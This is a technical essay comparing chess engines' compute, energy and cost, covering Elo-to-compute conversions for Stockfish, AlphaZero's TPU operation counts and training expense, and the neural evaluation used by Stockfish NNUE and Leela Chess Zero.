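Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 are 379 points apart on the CCRL list. The formula and the slope from the long history convert that gap into quite different savings:

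Stockfish formula: exp(379 ÷ 142.987) = exp(2.65) = 14

positions per second: 10^(379 ÷ 242) = 10^1.57 = 37

The table adds the other estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Elo per doubling | Multiplier for 379 points |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish speedups (Erdil and colleagues) | 99 | 14 |
| Belle (Grace) | 77 | 30 |
| 1957 to 2019, positions per second (Thompson and colleagues) | 73 | 37 |
| Deep Blue team, 1995 (Thompson and colleagues) | 60 | 79 |
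| 2008 hardware change, upper end (Grace) | 30 | 6,400 |
| Changes in speed and rating (Thompson and colleagues) | 28 | 12,000 |

The direct measurement in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* was 32-fold, closest to the estimates from Belle and the long history. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because Belle's figure is for play rated below 2000, the long history combines 60 years of different programs, and both versions of Stockfish are far stronger than any human.

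The long history has a lower slope than the Stockfish data, which is odd because its faster programs generally also had better software, and that should make speed look more valuable than it is for a single program. One likely reason is that the developers measured speedups by playing Stockfish against itself, which exaggerates rating differences. If so, the rating gap should also come from self-play. The Stockfish team puts that gap at 631 points, which the formula converts to an 82-fold saving, two and a half times the measured saving. With the CCRL gap, the formula gives less than half the measured saving.

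The choice of rating software can have a similar effect. In the forum thread *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (Rebel, 2021), one contributor warns that BayesElo, which calculates ratings from game results, may shrink the gains of the newest engines by as much as half compared with Ordo, another rating program. This is a guess, but halving a rating gap would reduce the multiplier to its square root, so 14 would become 3.8 and 37 would become 6.

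A small difference in slope also matters more as the gap grows. For 100 points, the Stockfish formula gives a factor of 2.0 and the long history gives 2.6. For 1,000 points, the factors are about 1,100 and 13,600. A conversion that is good enough for two successive versions of an engine can be wrong by a factor of ten over a few decades.

Erdil and colleagues find that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, with a jump in 2020 when the program adopted a neural-network evaluation. That compounds to about 120-fold over 11 years. Converting the same rating gains at 73 points per doubling would give 82 percent a year, or about 700-fold.

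The choice of constant also affects their main result, the returns to research effort, which is the percentage by which efficiency eventually grows for each 1 percent of growth in research input. They measure research input by the number of test-game experiments the Stockfish project completes each day. They estimate the returns at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. In their model, using 73 points per doubling instead of 99 multiplies the estimate by 1.36, to about 1.12. The uncertainty in the conversion therefore moves the result by about two standard errors, from diminishing returns to slightly increasing ones.

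Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a single multiplier is a simplification, because a software improvement can save more compute in large searches than in small ones. They argue that an imperfect measure of software efficiency is better than none. That is fair for a general trend, but a constant 99 points per doubling matches Hippke's table only at around half a million to a million positions per move.

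The same problem arises in image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu find that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress can vary by about a factor of ten, depending on how hard the target accuracy is to reach. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano expects typical estimates for chess to fall between the results of his two proposed matches, one on old hardware and one on new.

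### Ratings tied to a machine

Nobody seems to have redone these long histories in instructions, joules or dollars in 2025 or 2026. In November 2025, John Kominek, who ran the self-play experiments with successive versions of Stockfish, wrote in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* that he had been sharing measurements of how engines' scaling curves have changed. Using a separate curve for each engine would avoid choosing one number of points per doubling for the whole history.

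*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) uses chess engines to compare programming languages and defines its ratings more strictly, as "Elo at TC=120s+1s on this hardware". TC is the time control, here two minutes a game plus one second a move. Switching to another computer means repeating part of the measurement. A long history with ratings defined this way would require running every program on the same machine with fixed thinking times, which rules out Deep Blue.

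## AlphaZero on four TPUs, and the Stockfish it played

AlphaZero is an exception in the long histories because it searches so few positions for its strength. It does far more work on each position, and that work is easy to count because its neural network does the same arithmetic every time. The work of its opponent, Stockfish 8, is harder to count because DeepMind published Stockfish's speed in positions per second, but nobody seems to have published the number of instructions it executes per position.

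### Three billion operations per position

*A0 policy head ambiguity* (Shawul, 2019) quotes DeepMind's description of the network. The network's body has one convolutional layer followed by 19 residual blocks of two convolutional layers each. A convolutional layer calculates new values for each square from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours. Every layer in the body produces 256 values, or channels, per square. A residual block adds its input to the output of its two layers, which takes almost no extra arithmetic.

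*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also gives 19 blocks of two layers each. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) counts 20 layers in the body because it treats each block as one layer. Reading that as 20 convolutions gives about half the correct number of operations.

For one full-sized layer, the count is:

64 squares × 9 squares in each neighbourhood × 256 input channels × 256 output channels = 37.7 million multiply-and-adds

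For squares on the edge of the board, some of the nine neighbouring squares don't exist, so the network uses zeros instead. About 16 percent of the multiplications involve one of these zeros. The count includes these multiplications because the first TPU can't skip them.

The first layer is smaller because its input has 119 planes, each with one number per square. The planes record the current position, the seven before it, and details such as castling rights. The body feeds two heads, a policy head that outputs the move probabilities and a value head that outputs the value.

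| Part of the network | Multiply-and-adds |
|---|---|
| First convolution, 119 planes to 256 channels | 17.5 million |
| 38 convolutions in the 19 blocks | 1,434 million |
| Policy head | 38.9 million |
| Value head | 0.03 million |
| Total | 1,491 million |

Counting each multiply-and-add as two operations gives 2.98 billion operations per position. Shawul was unsure whether the first layer of the policy head covers nine squares or one, and this is the main uncertainty in the total. The table uses nine. If the layer covers one, the total falls by about 2 percent.

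The formula for convolutional layers in Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute, as printed, uses the size of the board where it should use the size of the neighbourhood each filter covers. For AlphaZero it would give about 21 billion operations, seven times the correct number.

### Running the network on four TPUs

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe the chip that AlphaZero used. Its matrix unit is a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers running at 700 MHz:

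65,536 multipliers × 2 operations × 700 million cycles per second = 92 trillion operations per second (92 TOPS)

Four TPUs have a peak of 368 TOPS. Each TPU's multiplier grid matches the width of AlphaZero's network, so in one cycle it can multiply the 256 values for one square by a 256 × 256 block of weights. A full-sized layer needs nine such blocks for each of 64 squares, or 576 cycles. The whole network needs about 23,000 cycles per position, compared with about ten for Deep Blue's chip. Four TPUs could therefore evaluate at most about 120,000 positions a second.

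AlphaZero's reported speeds are half to two thirds of that:

60,000 positions/s × 2.98 billion = 179 TOPS, or 49 percent of peak

80,000 positions/s × 2.98 billion = 239 TOPS, or 65 percent of peak

These rates are plausible for this chip. Jouppi and colleagues measured six of Google's networks on it and found speeds from 2.8 to 86 TOPS. The fastest, CNN0, appears to be from AlphaGo. They mention that one of the six networks comes from AlphaGo, and CNN0 uses each weight 361 times per input, which is the number of points on a Go board.

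AlphaZero uses each weight only 64 times per chess position, which makes it harder to keep the TPU's multipliers busy. The network has about 23 million weights. If each takes one byte, the TPU needs 0.7 milliseconds to read them all from memory, and in that time it could evaluate about 21 positions. To run near its peak, it has to evaluate at least that many together. The search must therefore choose a batch of positions before it has results for any of them, so some of the choices are probably worse. Deep Blue's parallel search had a similar problem.

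AlphaZero must also have done most of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers, because four TPUs would otherwise have been too slow to search 80,000 positions a second. A TPU runs at half speed if either the weights or the values they multiply have 16 bits instead of 8, and at a quarter if both do, which would give four TPUs a peak of only 184 or 92 TOPS. Strictly speaking, then, AlphaZero's network used hardly any FLOP when playing. Jouppi and colleagues report that an 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and that an 8-bit addition can take a thirteenth of the energy.

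All of this assumes that the network runs once for each position in DeepMind's count. The network doesn't need to evaluate positions where the game is already over, so the true number of operations may be slightly lower.

### Stockfish's instructions

AlphaZero and Stockfish played two main matches. For the 2017 match, DeepMind reported that Stockfish used 64 threads but did not name the processor, so Stockfish's speed of 70 million positions a second can't be converted into clock cycles. In the later match, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish ran on two 22-core Intel Xeon processors at 2.2 GHz. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives its speed in that match as 60 million positions a second.

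44 cores × 2.2 billion cycles/s ÷ 60 million positions/s = 1,600 cycles per position

That is about half as many cycles as Stockfish 8 needed on an Athlon 64. The number of instructions per cycle is an assumption. These processors can complete about four, but one or two is more realistic because chess programs branch unpredictably and often wait for memory. At that rate, Stockfish would execute 1,600 to 3,200 instructions per position, or 97 to 194 billion a second. Even at four instructions per cycle, it would execute only 387 billion a second. The processors may have run somewhat faster than their rated 2.2 GHz, which would raise all these figures.

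AlphaZero's 179 trillion operations a second are 920 to 1,850 times Stockfish's 97 to 194 billion instructions. AlphaZero searched a thousandth as many positions, so it did roughly a million times as many operations on each one. Counting operations instead of positions therefore turns Hassabis's thousandfold gain in efficiency into a loss of about the same size.

The comparison counts 8-bit arithmetic operations for AlphaZero and processor instructions for Stockfish, which are not equivalent. One Stockfish instruction can handle 64 bits, and counting each instruction as eight 8-bit operations would reduce AlphaZero's compute advantage to a factor of between 115 and 230.

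Counting instructions for both programs reverses the result. One TPU instruction can start thousands of cycles of matrix arithmetic, and Jouppi and colleagues put the average at 10 to 20 cycles per instruction. At that rate, AlphaZero's four TPUs executed only 140 to 280 million instructions a second, hundreds of times fewer than Stockfish. This doesn't mean AlphaZero did less computing, because instruction counts are useful only for comparing processors of a similar kind.

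### Watts

Jouppi and colleagues measured the power drawn by TPUs and by the Intel Haswell processors that Google used in the same data centres. A busy TPU drew 40 watts and a busy 18-core Haswell drew 145 watts. A server with two Haswells and four TPUs drew 384 watts, less than the 455 watts of a server with two Haswells alone, because its Haswells were less busy.

The measurements on CNN0 are probably a better guide for AlphaZero. When the TPUs ran that network at full load, the host server, including its two Haswells, used 69 percent of its full power. The server and TPUs together used 118 watts per TPU, or 472 watts for all four.

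Stockfish's Xeons were the next generation after Haswell and had four more cores each. Nobody seems to have published their power use in the match, so the table uses the Haswell server for Stockfish.

| | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 | AlphaZero ÷ Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 60,000 | 60 million | 0.001 |
| Operations or instructions per second | 179 trillion | 97 to 194 billion | 920 to 1,850 |
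| Power of the main chips | 160 W | 290 W | 0.55 |
| Power of the whole server | 384 to 472 W | 455 W | 0.84 to 1.04 |
| Energy per position | 6.4 to 7.9 millijoules | 7.6 microjoules | 840 to 1,040 |

The roughly thousandfold gap in operations disappears when the machines are compared by watts. The row for the main chips is misleading because AlphaZero's TPUs needed a host computer to run the search. DeepMind gave AlphaZero 44 CPU cores, the same number as Stockfish. If all of them had been busy, AlphaZero's server would have drawn about 615 watts, a third more than Stockfish's. But Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, wrote in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018) that the program was not limited by the CPU and that most of the cores were idle during play.

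TPUs do a lot of arithmetic for the power they use because they do little else. A general-purpose processor has to fetch, decode and schedule every instruction, and much of its circuitry predicts what the program will do next. Control circuits take up only 2 percent of a TPU chip. The matrix unit also passes numbers directly from one multiplier to the next, so it doesn't have to read them from memory each time.

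### Were the two machines a fair match?

Chess programmers argued about this as soon as DeepMind published the first results. In the forum thread *AlphaGo and Stockfish played on similar hardware*, H. G. Muller objected to comparing the machines in FLOP because those are the operations neural networks need. He argued that one could just as well count compare-and-branch instructions, which Stockfish needs, and make the CPU look infinitely more powerful than the TPU. He thought transistors, chip area and power were fairer measures, and by those a TPU is a smaller device than a server processor.

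According to published figures, a Haswell has an area of 662 square millimetres and a TPU at most half that, so four TPUs have no more area than two Haswells. They probably have fewer transistors too, because Google made them with coarser circuits. If the host processors are included, AlphaZero's machine had up to twice as much silicon as Stockfish's, though much of it was idle.

A contributor, Milos, replied that an ordinary computer could not do what the TPUs did. In another thread, *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo*, he estimated that running AlphaZero at the same speed would take about 2,000 Haswell cores. The measurements by Jouppi and colleagues give similar numbers. A Haswell processor is rated at 2.6 TOPS for 8-bit operations, so reaching 179 TOPS would take 69 of them, or about 1,240 cores. In practice, a two-processor Haswell server ran CNN0 80 times as fast with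 four TPUs as without them, which suggests about 2,900 cores.

Eighty such servers would draw 36 kilowatts. On one of them, AlphaZero would search about 750 to 1,000 positions a second. Milos was right that AlphaZero depended on special hardware, but this doesn't refute Muller's argument about how much power or silicon the machines used. Richard Delorme, another contributor, accepted the estimate of 2,000 cores but still thought a match between four TPUs and 64 Haswell cores was fair, because the TPUs were smaller and used less power.

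Milos made the better objection that AlphaZero had chips designed for its kind of calculation and Stockfish did not. He suggested giving Stockfish four FPGAs, chips that users can rewire for a particular task, to generate moves and evaluate positions, and guessed that this would make it 20 to 40 times faster. The speed-up is speculative, but the idea is sound, since Deep Blue's chips did both jobs on about a watt each. Comparing the programs at equal power therefore doesn't isolate the contribution of better methods. Part of AlphaZero's energy efficiency comes from the TPU, and a Stockfish with its own chips might have matched that efficiency.

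The price comparison is less clear. Milos valued a TPU at two high-end graphics processors costing $3,000 each, which makes four TPUs worth $24,000, compared with $3,000 for a 32-core computer. In an earlier post he had priced a machine able to run AlphaZero at only $9,000. DeepMind later compared a TPU to one such graphics card, an NVIDIA Titan V, which would halve the $24,000 to $12,000. Google did not sell TPUs, and Jouppi and colleagues could not publish their cost. They used watts instead, because a machine's power use in a data centre is correlated with the total cost of buying and running it. By that measure, AlphaZero and Stockfish cost about the same to run.

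### Equal strength at a tenth of the time

AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, so the ratios so far are not efficiency gains. In the later match, it won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000, scoring 57 percent, which is a lead of about 50 Elo points. In the 2017 match, it won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of about 100 points. Stockfish had more favourable conditions in the later match, including 32 GB of memory for storing positions instead of 1 GB, and both programs could choose how long to spend on each move.

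Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero with less time while Stockfish kept its full allowance. AlphaZero still won with a tenth as much, when it was searching about 10,000 times fewer positions. For the same strength it would have needed even less, so these gains are lower limits:

positions: 60 million ÷ 6,000 = 10,000

energy: 455 W ÷ (472 W × 0.1) = 9.6

operations: 97 to 194 billion ÷ 17.9 trillion = 0.005 to 0.011

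AlphaZero was therefore at least 10,000 times more efficient than Stockfish in positions searched and about ten times more efficient in energy, but it needed up to 90 to 180 times as many operations. The energy result is fairly robust, since the gain would still be about sevenfold if every host core were busy. The gain could be smaller if Stockfish drew much less than 455 watts, which is possible because chess programs use few of the processor's vector instructions, which draw a lot of power. These figures apply only to long games, which favour AlphaZero.

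### Self-play and weight updates

These figures exclude training. During training, 5,000 first-generation TPUs ran games between copies of the current network (self-play), while a much smaller number of second-generation TPUs used positions from those games to adjust the network's weights.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulated games for each move of self-play, and Silver and colleagues report that this took 40 milliseconds. That is 20,000 positions a second, exactly a quarter of the 80,000 that AlphaZero searched on four TPUs, so each self-play game seems to have run on one TPU. Over nine hours, the total is:

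5,000 TPUs × 32,400 s × 20,000 positions/s = 3.2 × 10^12 positions

3.2 × 10^12 positions × 2.98 billion = 9.7 × 10^21 operations

The 44 million games AlphaZero played in training provide a check. Dividing the positions by 800 and then by 44 million gives 92 moves per game, or 46 by each side, which is a normal length. The total number of operations can't be much higher, because 5,000 TPUs running at their peak for nine hours would do only 1.5 × 10^22.

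The weight updates took far less. DeepMind trained the network in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. An update requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so each position costs three times as much as an evaluation:

700,000 × 4,096 × 3 × 2.98 billion = 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP

Self-play therefore took about 380 times as many operations as the weight updates. AlphaZero evaluated about 800 positions to produce one training example, but learning from an example took as much compute as three evaluations.

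Epoch AI's figure for AlphaZero, 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, is about one-ninetieth of the self-play total and four times the count for weight updates. Epoch AI's table doesn't show how the figure was calculated, but 64 devices rated at 180 trillion FLOP/s would produce the same total in nine hours at 30 percent of peak. The 2017 paper lists 64 second-generation TPUs for the weight updates, so Epoch AI's figure probably leaves out self-play.

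It may also overstate the weight updates. The 2018 paper lists 16 second-generation TPUs instead of 64. Google mounted these chips in groups of four, and 180 trillion FLOP/s is the rating for a group. The two numbers agree if 64 is a count of chips and 16 is a count of groups. In that case, the hardware could have performed at most 9.3 × 10^19 FLOP in nine hours, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate, and the weight updates would have used 27 percent of that maximum.

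An estimate of the compute used to produce AlphaZero has to include self-play, because the TPUs generated the training games and this took almost all of the computing that DeepMind used. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* measures training in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine doing 10^15 FLOP/s for a day. In that unit, self-play took about 112 and the weight updates 0.3. The weight updates alone are more comparable with estimates for networks trained on human games, which don't include the effort of the people who played them. Whether self-play is included changes the total by far more than the factor of two or three that OpenAI aims to keep its estimates within.

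### What the training cost

The 5,000 TPUs used 4,300 to 5,300 kilowatt-hours in nine hours, at 96 to 118 watts per TPU, including a share of the host server. The second-generation TPUs probably added little because there were few. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost about $500, not including cooling.

Renting the hardware would have cost much more. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* uses Google's price of $6.50 per TPU-hour in March 2018. It estimates that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, used 6,380 TPUs for three days of self-play, at a cost of about $3 million. The same price gives a tenth of that for AlphaZero:

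5,000 TPUs × 9 hours × $6.50 = $292,500

This is probably too high, because Google charged that price to rent a group of four faster, second-generation TPU chips.

For a company that owns its chips, the cost is even lower. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* cites a statement by Hassabis that DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on hardware worth as much as $35 million, which it also used for other projects. If AlphaZero used similar hardware, and that hardware ran constantly for three years, nine hours would account for about $12,000 of the purchase price.

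AlphaZero's training therefore cost about $500 in electricity, $12,000 as a share of the hardware cost, or $290,000 in rent. These figures leave out earlier experiments, which AI Impacts includes in its estimate of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero benefited from that work because DeepMind reused the search settings it had tuned for AlphaGo Zero.

A comparison at equal strength would also count only part of the training run. In games at one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. By then it had used 20,000 TPU-hours of self-play, which would cost $130,000 to rent.

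### Spreading the training over games

Training used 45,000 TPU-hours of self-play. Choosing a move on four TPUs for one minute takes a fifteenth of a TPU-hour, so self-play used as many TPU-hours as 675,000 such moves, or 13,500 games if AlphaZero makes 50 moves in each. The table adds an equal share of the training to each move.

| Games with the trained network | Training per move | Playing per move | Total ÷ playing alone |
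|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,850 | $0.43 | 13,500 |
| 100 | $58.50 | $0.43 | 136 |
| 1,000 | $5.85 | $0.43 | 14.5 |
| 13,500 | $0.43 | $0.43 | 2 |
| 1 million | $0.006 | $0.43 | 1.01 |

The dollar amounts use the rental price, but the last column would be about the same if calculated from operations or energy, because training and playing used the same kind of chip. That column depends heavily on thinking time. At one second per move, playing would take 810,000 games to cost as much as training.

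DeepMind's own use was probably closer to the middle of the table than to the bottom. The 2017 paper reports 100 games against Stockfish from the normal starting position and 1,200 more from common openings. The 2018 paper adds the match of 1,000 games and several others, possibly with a newly trained network. DeepMind never released the program. Lai said it was too closely tied to the company's internal systems and that publishing the methods was more useful.

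Spread over a thousand games, training raises AlphaZero's energy per move to about 14 times Stockfish's, assuming equal time and ignoring Stockfish's own development. AlphaZero's tenfold advantage at equal strength becomes a disadvantage. Over a million games, training adds little. Leaving training out is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much energy a strong move takes once a network exists, but it gives the wrong answer for someone deciding whether to build one.

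### What Stockfish cost to develop

Testing Stockfish also took a great deal of computing. Volunteers lend their computers to play test games, and developers keep the changes that help it win. These games improve Stockfish much as self-play improves AlphaZero.

Elsewhere in the *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero* thread, one contributor claimed that training AlphaZero had taken far less energy than this testing. Rémi Coulom thought that about 100 volunteers could repeat the training in a few months, which he considered less effort than had already gone into Stockfish. Milos disagreed, pointing out that volunteers' graphics cards use about 250 watts each, compared with 10 to 15 watts for a CPU core. He added that Leela Zero, a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, had needed a month and 1,000 volunteers to play as many games as DeepMind's program played in three hours.

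Nobody in the thread worked out the energy. At 10 to 15 watts per core, the 4,300 to 5,300 kilowatt-hours AlphaZero used would run one CPU core for 33 to 61 years, or 1,000 cores for 12 to 22 days. Stockfish's volunteers had been running tests for more than four years by the end of 2017, so unless they contributed only a handful of cores on average, the testing used more electricity than AlphaZero's final training run. Milos's objection applies to repeating the training on home computers, which would take far more energy than it did on TPUs.

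The result is the opposite when compute is measured in operations. A 2.2 GHz core that completes 1.5 instructions per cycle would need about 93,000 years to execute as many instructions as AlphaZero's self-play used operations. A thousand such cores, supplied by volunteers, would need about 93 years.

The two development totals also cover different things. Stockfish's covers the testing that produced a long series of improved versions, while AlphaZero's covers the nine hours that produced a single network and leaves out earlier experiments. Stockfish's programmers also contributed years of unpaid work that doesn't appear in any count of joules or operations. But anyone can download Stockfish, so its development total is spread over an enormous number of games and adds almost nothing to each move.

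## Neural evaluation on CPUs and GPUs: Stockfish NNUE, Leela Chess Zero and chess transformers

Later programs combine features that distinguished Stockfish 8 from AlphaZero. Stockfish has used a neural network since 2020 but still runs on CPUs. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, runs on graphics processors (GPUs) that anyone can buy. Some recent networks play well without tree search.

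### Updating a network instead of recomputing it

Stockfish's network is an NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". In the 2020 version, described in *Stockfish NNUE*, each input represents a king on one square and another piece on another, such as a white king on g1 and a white knight on f3. The input is 1 if that combination is on the board and 0 if not. Each of the two kings has 41,024 inputs. The first layer uses 16-bit weights to turn each king's inputs into 256 numbers. Three small layers then reduce the resulting 512 numbers to 32, to 32 again, and then to a single score. These later layers have 8-bit weights, according to *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021).

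A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so the program can compute the first layer by adding up the weights for those pieces, which takes at most 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360 additions. The usual formula for a dense layer would give 41,024 × 256 × 2 = 21 million multiply-and-adds, or 42 million operations, but nearly all of them would multiply a weight by zero.

Stockfish needs far fewer operations if it already has the result for the previous position. When a knight moves, one input for each king changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Stockfish subtracts the 256 weights of the old input and adds those of the new one, which makes 1,024 operations for the two kings. A capture changes three inputs per king instead of two. When a king moves, all of its own inputs change, so Stockfish has to recompute that king's half of the result from scratch. The method works well with alpha-beta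 search because the search mostly steps between positions one move apart.

The network has since grown from 256 first-layer numbers per king to 3,072 in a 2025 copy of Stockfish's source code. The program multiplies the two kings' 6,144 numbers together in pairs, leaving 3,072, and passes these through layers of 15, 32 and 1. The layer of 15 also produces one extra number, so it counts as 16 here.

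| Operations per position | 2020 network | 2025 network |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, added up from scratch | 15,360 | 196,608 |
| First layer, updated after a move without a capture | 1,024 | 12,288 |
| Everything after the first layer | 34,880 | 103,360 |
| Total without the update | 50,240 | 299,968 |
| Total with the update | 35,904 | 115,648 |

The update saves 29 percent of the operations in the 2020 network and 61 percent in the 2025 one. In the older network, skipping the zeros saved far more operations than the update did. One AlphaZero evaluation takes 2.98 billion operations, as many as about 26,000 evaluations by the 2025 network, the larger of the two.

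The totals are upper limits because the code also skips zeros in the second layer's inputs. The number of zeros depends on training. A developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) says that a network trained with a new method has fewer zeros and is therefore a little slower.

The latest release, Stockfish 19, uses the SFNNv16 network, but the announcement doesn't give the network's layer sizes. The network's inputs differ from those of the 2025 network above. In November 2025, the developers added "threat" inputs, which represent pairs of pieces where one attacks the other's square, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). One move can change several threats because it opens some lines and blocks others.

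Chris Bao, who wrote that change, guesses in the forum thread *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (2026) that a 100 MB network with threat inputs has a first layer of 1,024 numbers, and expects one with 3,072 to be about 100 Elo weaker. If Stockfish now uses 1,024 and the later layers are unchanged, a move without a capture takes about 40,000 operations, plus 2,048 for each threat that appears or disappears. A move would have to change 37 threats to reach the 2025 total, so the current network may well do less arithmetic per position than its predecessor.

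### The gain on an unchanged CPU

NNUE is practical on a CPU because vector instructions apply one operation to many numbers at once. With instructions that process 64 bytes at a time, the 2025 network's 116,000 operations take only about 1,250 instructions. Stockfish 8 executed an estimated 1,600 to 3,200 instructions per position in total. The network's instruction count is therefore moderate by comparison, but its operation count is 36 to 72 times Stockfish 8's total instruction count.

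By August 2020, the network had made Stockfish about 100 Elo stronger, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. The formula that Erdil and colleagues use for Stockfish converts this into a twofold saving in time. Since the computer is the same, the saving in dollars is also twofold. The saving in energy is nearly the same, though perhaps slightly smaller because vector instructions draw more power. The saving in nodes is different:

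gain in nodes = gain in time × (old node rate ÷ new node rate)

Suppose the network halved the node rate. The table shows the gain in each unit, using Stockfish 8's instruction count for the older program and counting each instruction as one operation.

| Unit | Gain from NNUE in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Time, dollars | 2 |
| Energy | slightly under 2 |
| Nodes, if the node rate halved | 4 |
| Operations, on the same assumption | 0.17 to 0.33 |

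In strict FLOP there is no gain to calculate, because both versions work almost entirely in integers.

Measuring the change in node rate requires the same computer, settings and positions. The forum thread *237 Mn/s for Stockfish on an 2xEPYC 7742* (2019) includes a test from January 2020, before Stockfish had a neural network, on a 32-core Threadripper 3970X. Stockfish searched 71 million nodes per second with one thread per core and 111 million with two. With two threads, the rate for most positions was between 79 and 232 million. The thread also includes results from 196 to 275 million for the pair of server processors in its title, though the highest was for a hand-optimised version.

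The announcement of Stockfish 18 gives a speed of over 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware. That is faster than any of these results, so better hardware and code have more than made up for the extra work of running a network. At 40,000 to 116,000 operations per position, this speed requires about 20 to 58 trillion operations per second, compared with 179 trillion for AlphaZero's four TPUs. The Stockfish figure is rough because the program doesn't evaluate every position it counts and the lower end leaves out the threats.

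Operation counts are also a poor guide to Stockfish's speed. Until May 2026, Stockfish had a second, smaller network for positions where one side was far ahead in material. Based on the layer sizes in the 2025 code, the small network needed about 6,700 operations, a seventeenth as many as the large one. A developer found that removing the small network lowered the node rate by only 2.5 percent, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026). Either few positions used the small network or arithmetic takes up a small part of the running time.

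The developer argued that the small network had also been playing worse, because a slowdown of that size should have weakened Stockfish more than the tests showed. The formula gives an expected loss of 3.6 Elo. Stockfish lost about 3 Elo in fast games, which is close to what a slowdown alone would produce, and half an Elo point in very long ones. The long games fit the developer's explanation better, although a slowdown also matters less when there is more time to think.

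A gain measured on one CPU may not hold on another. Adding the threat inputs gained 13.9 ± 1.9 Elo on ARM processors, the type used in phones and many newer laptops, but the project's general tests at a similar time control implied a gain of about 4 Elo. By the formula, the change saved about 10 percent of the time on ARM and 3 percent in the general tests. During development, a contributor to *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025) relayed a remark by the developers that the change was neutral on x86, the usual type of processor in desktop PCs. The gain in the general tests also grew with thinking time, from about 2 Elo in fast games to 7 in very long ones.

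None of this includes training, which now relies on GPUs even though Stockfish needs only a CPU to play. Stockfish 19's developers used hundreds of billions of training positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. If there were 200 billion positions and each took one evaluation by a network that needs 15 billion operations, the scoring alone took 3 × 10^21 operations, about a third of the total for AlphaZero's self-play.

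### Leela Chess Zero's evaluations

Leela's networks have grown much more than its search has changed. Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* lists typical sizes for the older convolutional networks, which have the same layout as AlphaZero's. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer networks. Leela-CNN is a larger convolutional network that Leela has used in tournaments. Leela-CF is a transformer, a type of network in which every square can draw on information from every other square in a single layer.

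| Network | Operations per evaluation |
|---|---|
| 10 blocks, 128 channels | 0.4 billion |
| 20 blocks, 256 channels | 3.1 billion |
| 24 blocks, 320 channels | 5.7 billion |
| Leela-CNN, 40 blocks, 512 channels | 25 billion |
| Leela-CF, 15 transformer layers | 15 billion |

The first three totals leave out the output heads. For the last two, the table doubles the published figures of 12.5 and 7.6 billion FLOP, which appear to count a multiply-and-add as one operation. The layer sizes of Leela-CF show this:

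(4 × 1,024² + 2 × 1,024 × 1,536) × 15 layers × 64 squares = 7.0 billion multiply-and-adds

Interactions between squares account for most of the remaining 0.6 billion. Comparing the published 7.6 billion directly with AlphaZero's 2.98 billion would understate the difference by half.

Monroe and colleagues tested the networks on NVIDIA RTX 4090 and A100 GPUs, on which Leela-CNN averaged about 20,000 playouts (simulated lines of play) per second. Leela's node count is roughly its number of playouts. At 25 billion operations per evaluation, a new evaluation for every playout would take 500 trillion operations per second. But an A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s and an RTX 4090 about 330 trillion, enough for at most 12,500 to 13,200 evaluations per second. Unless Leela used 8-bit arithmetic, at least a third of the playouts needed no new evaluation, for example because they reached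 a position that the network had already scored. Leela therefore used far fewer operations per node than per evaluation.

A Leela-CNN evaluation takes 25 billion operations in any number format, but the format changes how fast a GPU can do them. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an A100 can do only 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, which would limit Leela-CNN to 780 evaluations a second. With 8-bit integers, the limit would be about 25,000, or 32 times as many.

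Batch size matters too, as it did on AlphaZero's TPUs. Leela-CNN has 195 million weights, or 390 MB at 16 bits each, and an A100 needs about 0.25 milliseconds to read them from memory. In that time it could do the arithmetic for three positions, so a batch of one reaches at most a third of its peak rate. The TPU needed larger batches because its memory was much slower relative to its arithmetic. In practice a GPU needs a batch larger than three, because one position doesn't occupy all of its circuits. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, speed also varies with the backend, the software that runs the network on a particular kind of hardware. A node rate for Leela is therefore meaningful only alongside the network, GPU, format and backend.

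### The Leela ratio

People who test Leela against Stockfish at home have to decide whether a GPU and a CPU are a fair match. For this they use the "Leela ratio", which takes the AlphaZero match as its standard:

Leela ratio = (Leela's nodes per second ÷ Stockfish's nodes per second) × 875

The constant is Stockfish's speed in the 2017 match divided by AlphaZero's (70 million ÷ 80,000). A ratio of 1 means that Stockfish is as many times faster than Leela as it was than AlphaZero in that match. In *my Lc0 spreadsheet* (2019), a contributor reports 18 million nodes per second for Stockfish on 12 CPU cores and 24,000 to 25,000 for Leela, which gives a ratio of about 1.2. Another contributor gave Stockfish two and a half times as much thinking time as Leela to bring the ratio close to 1.

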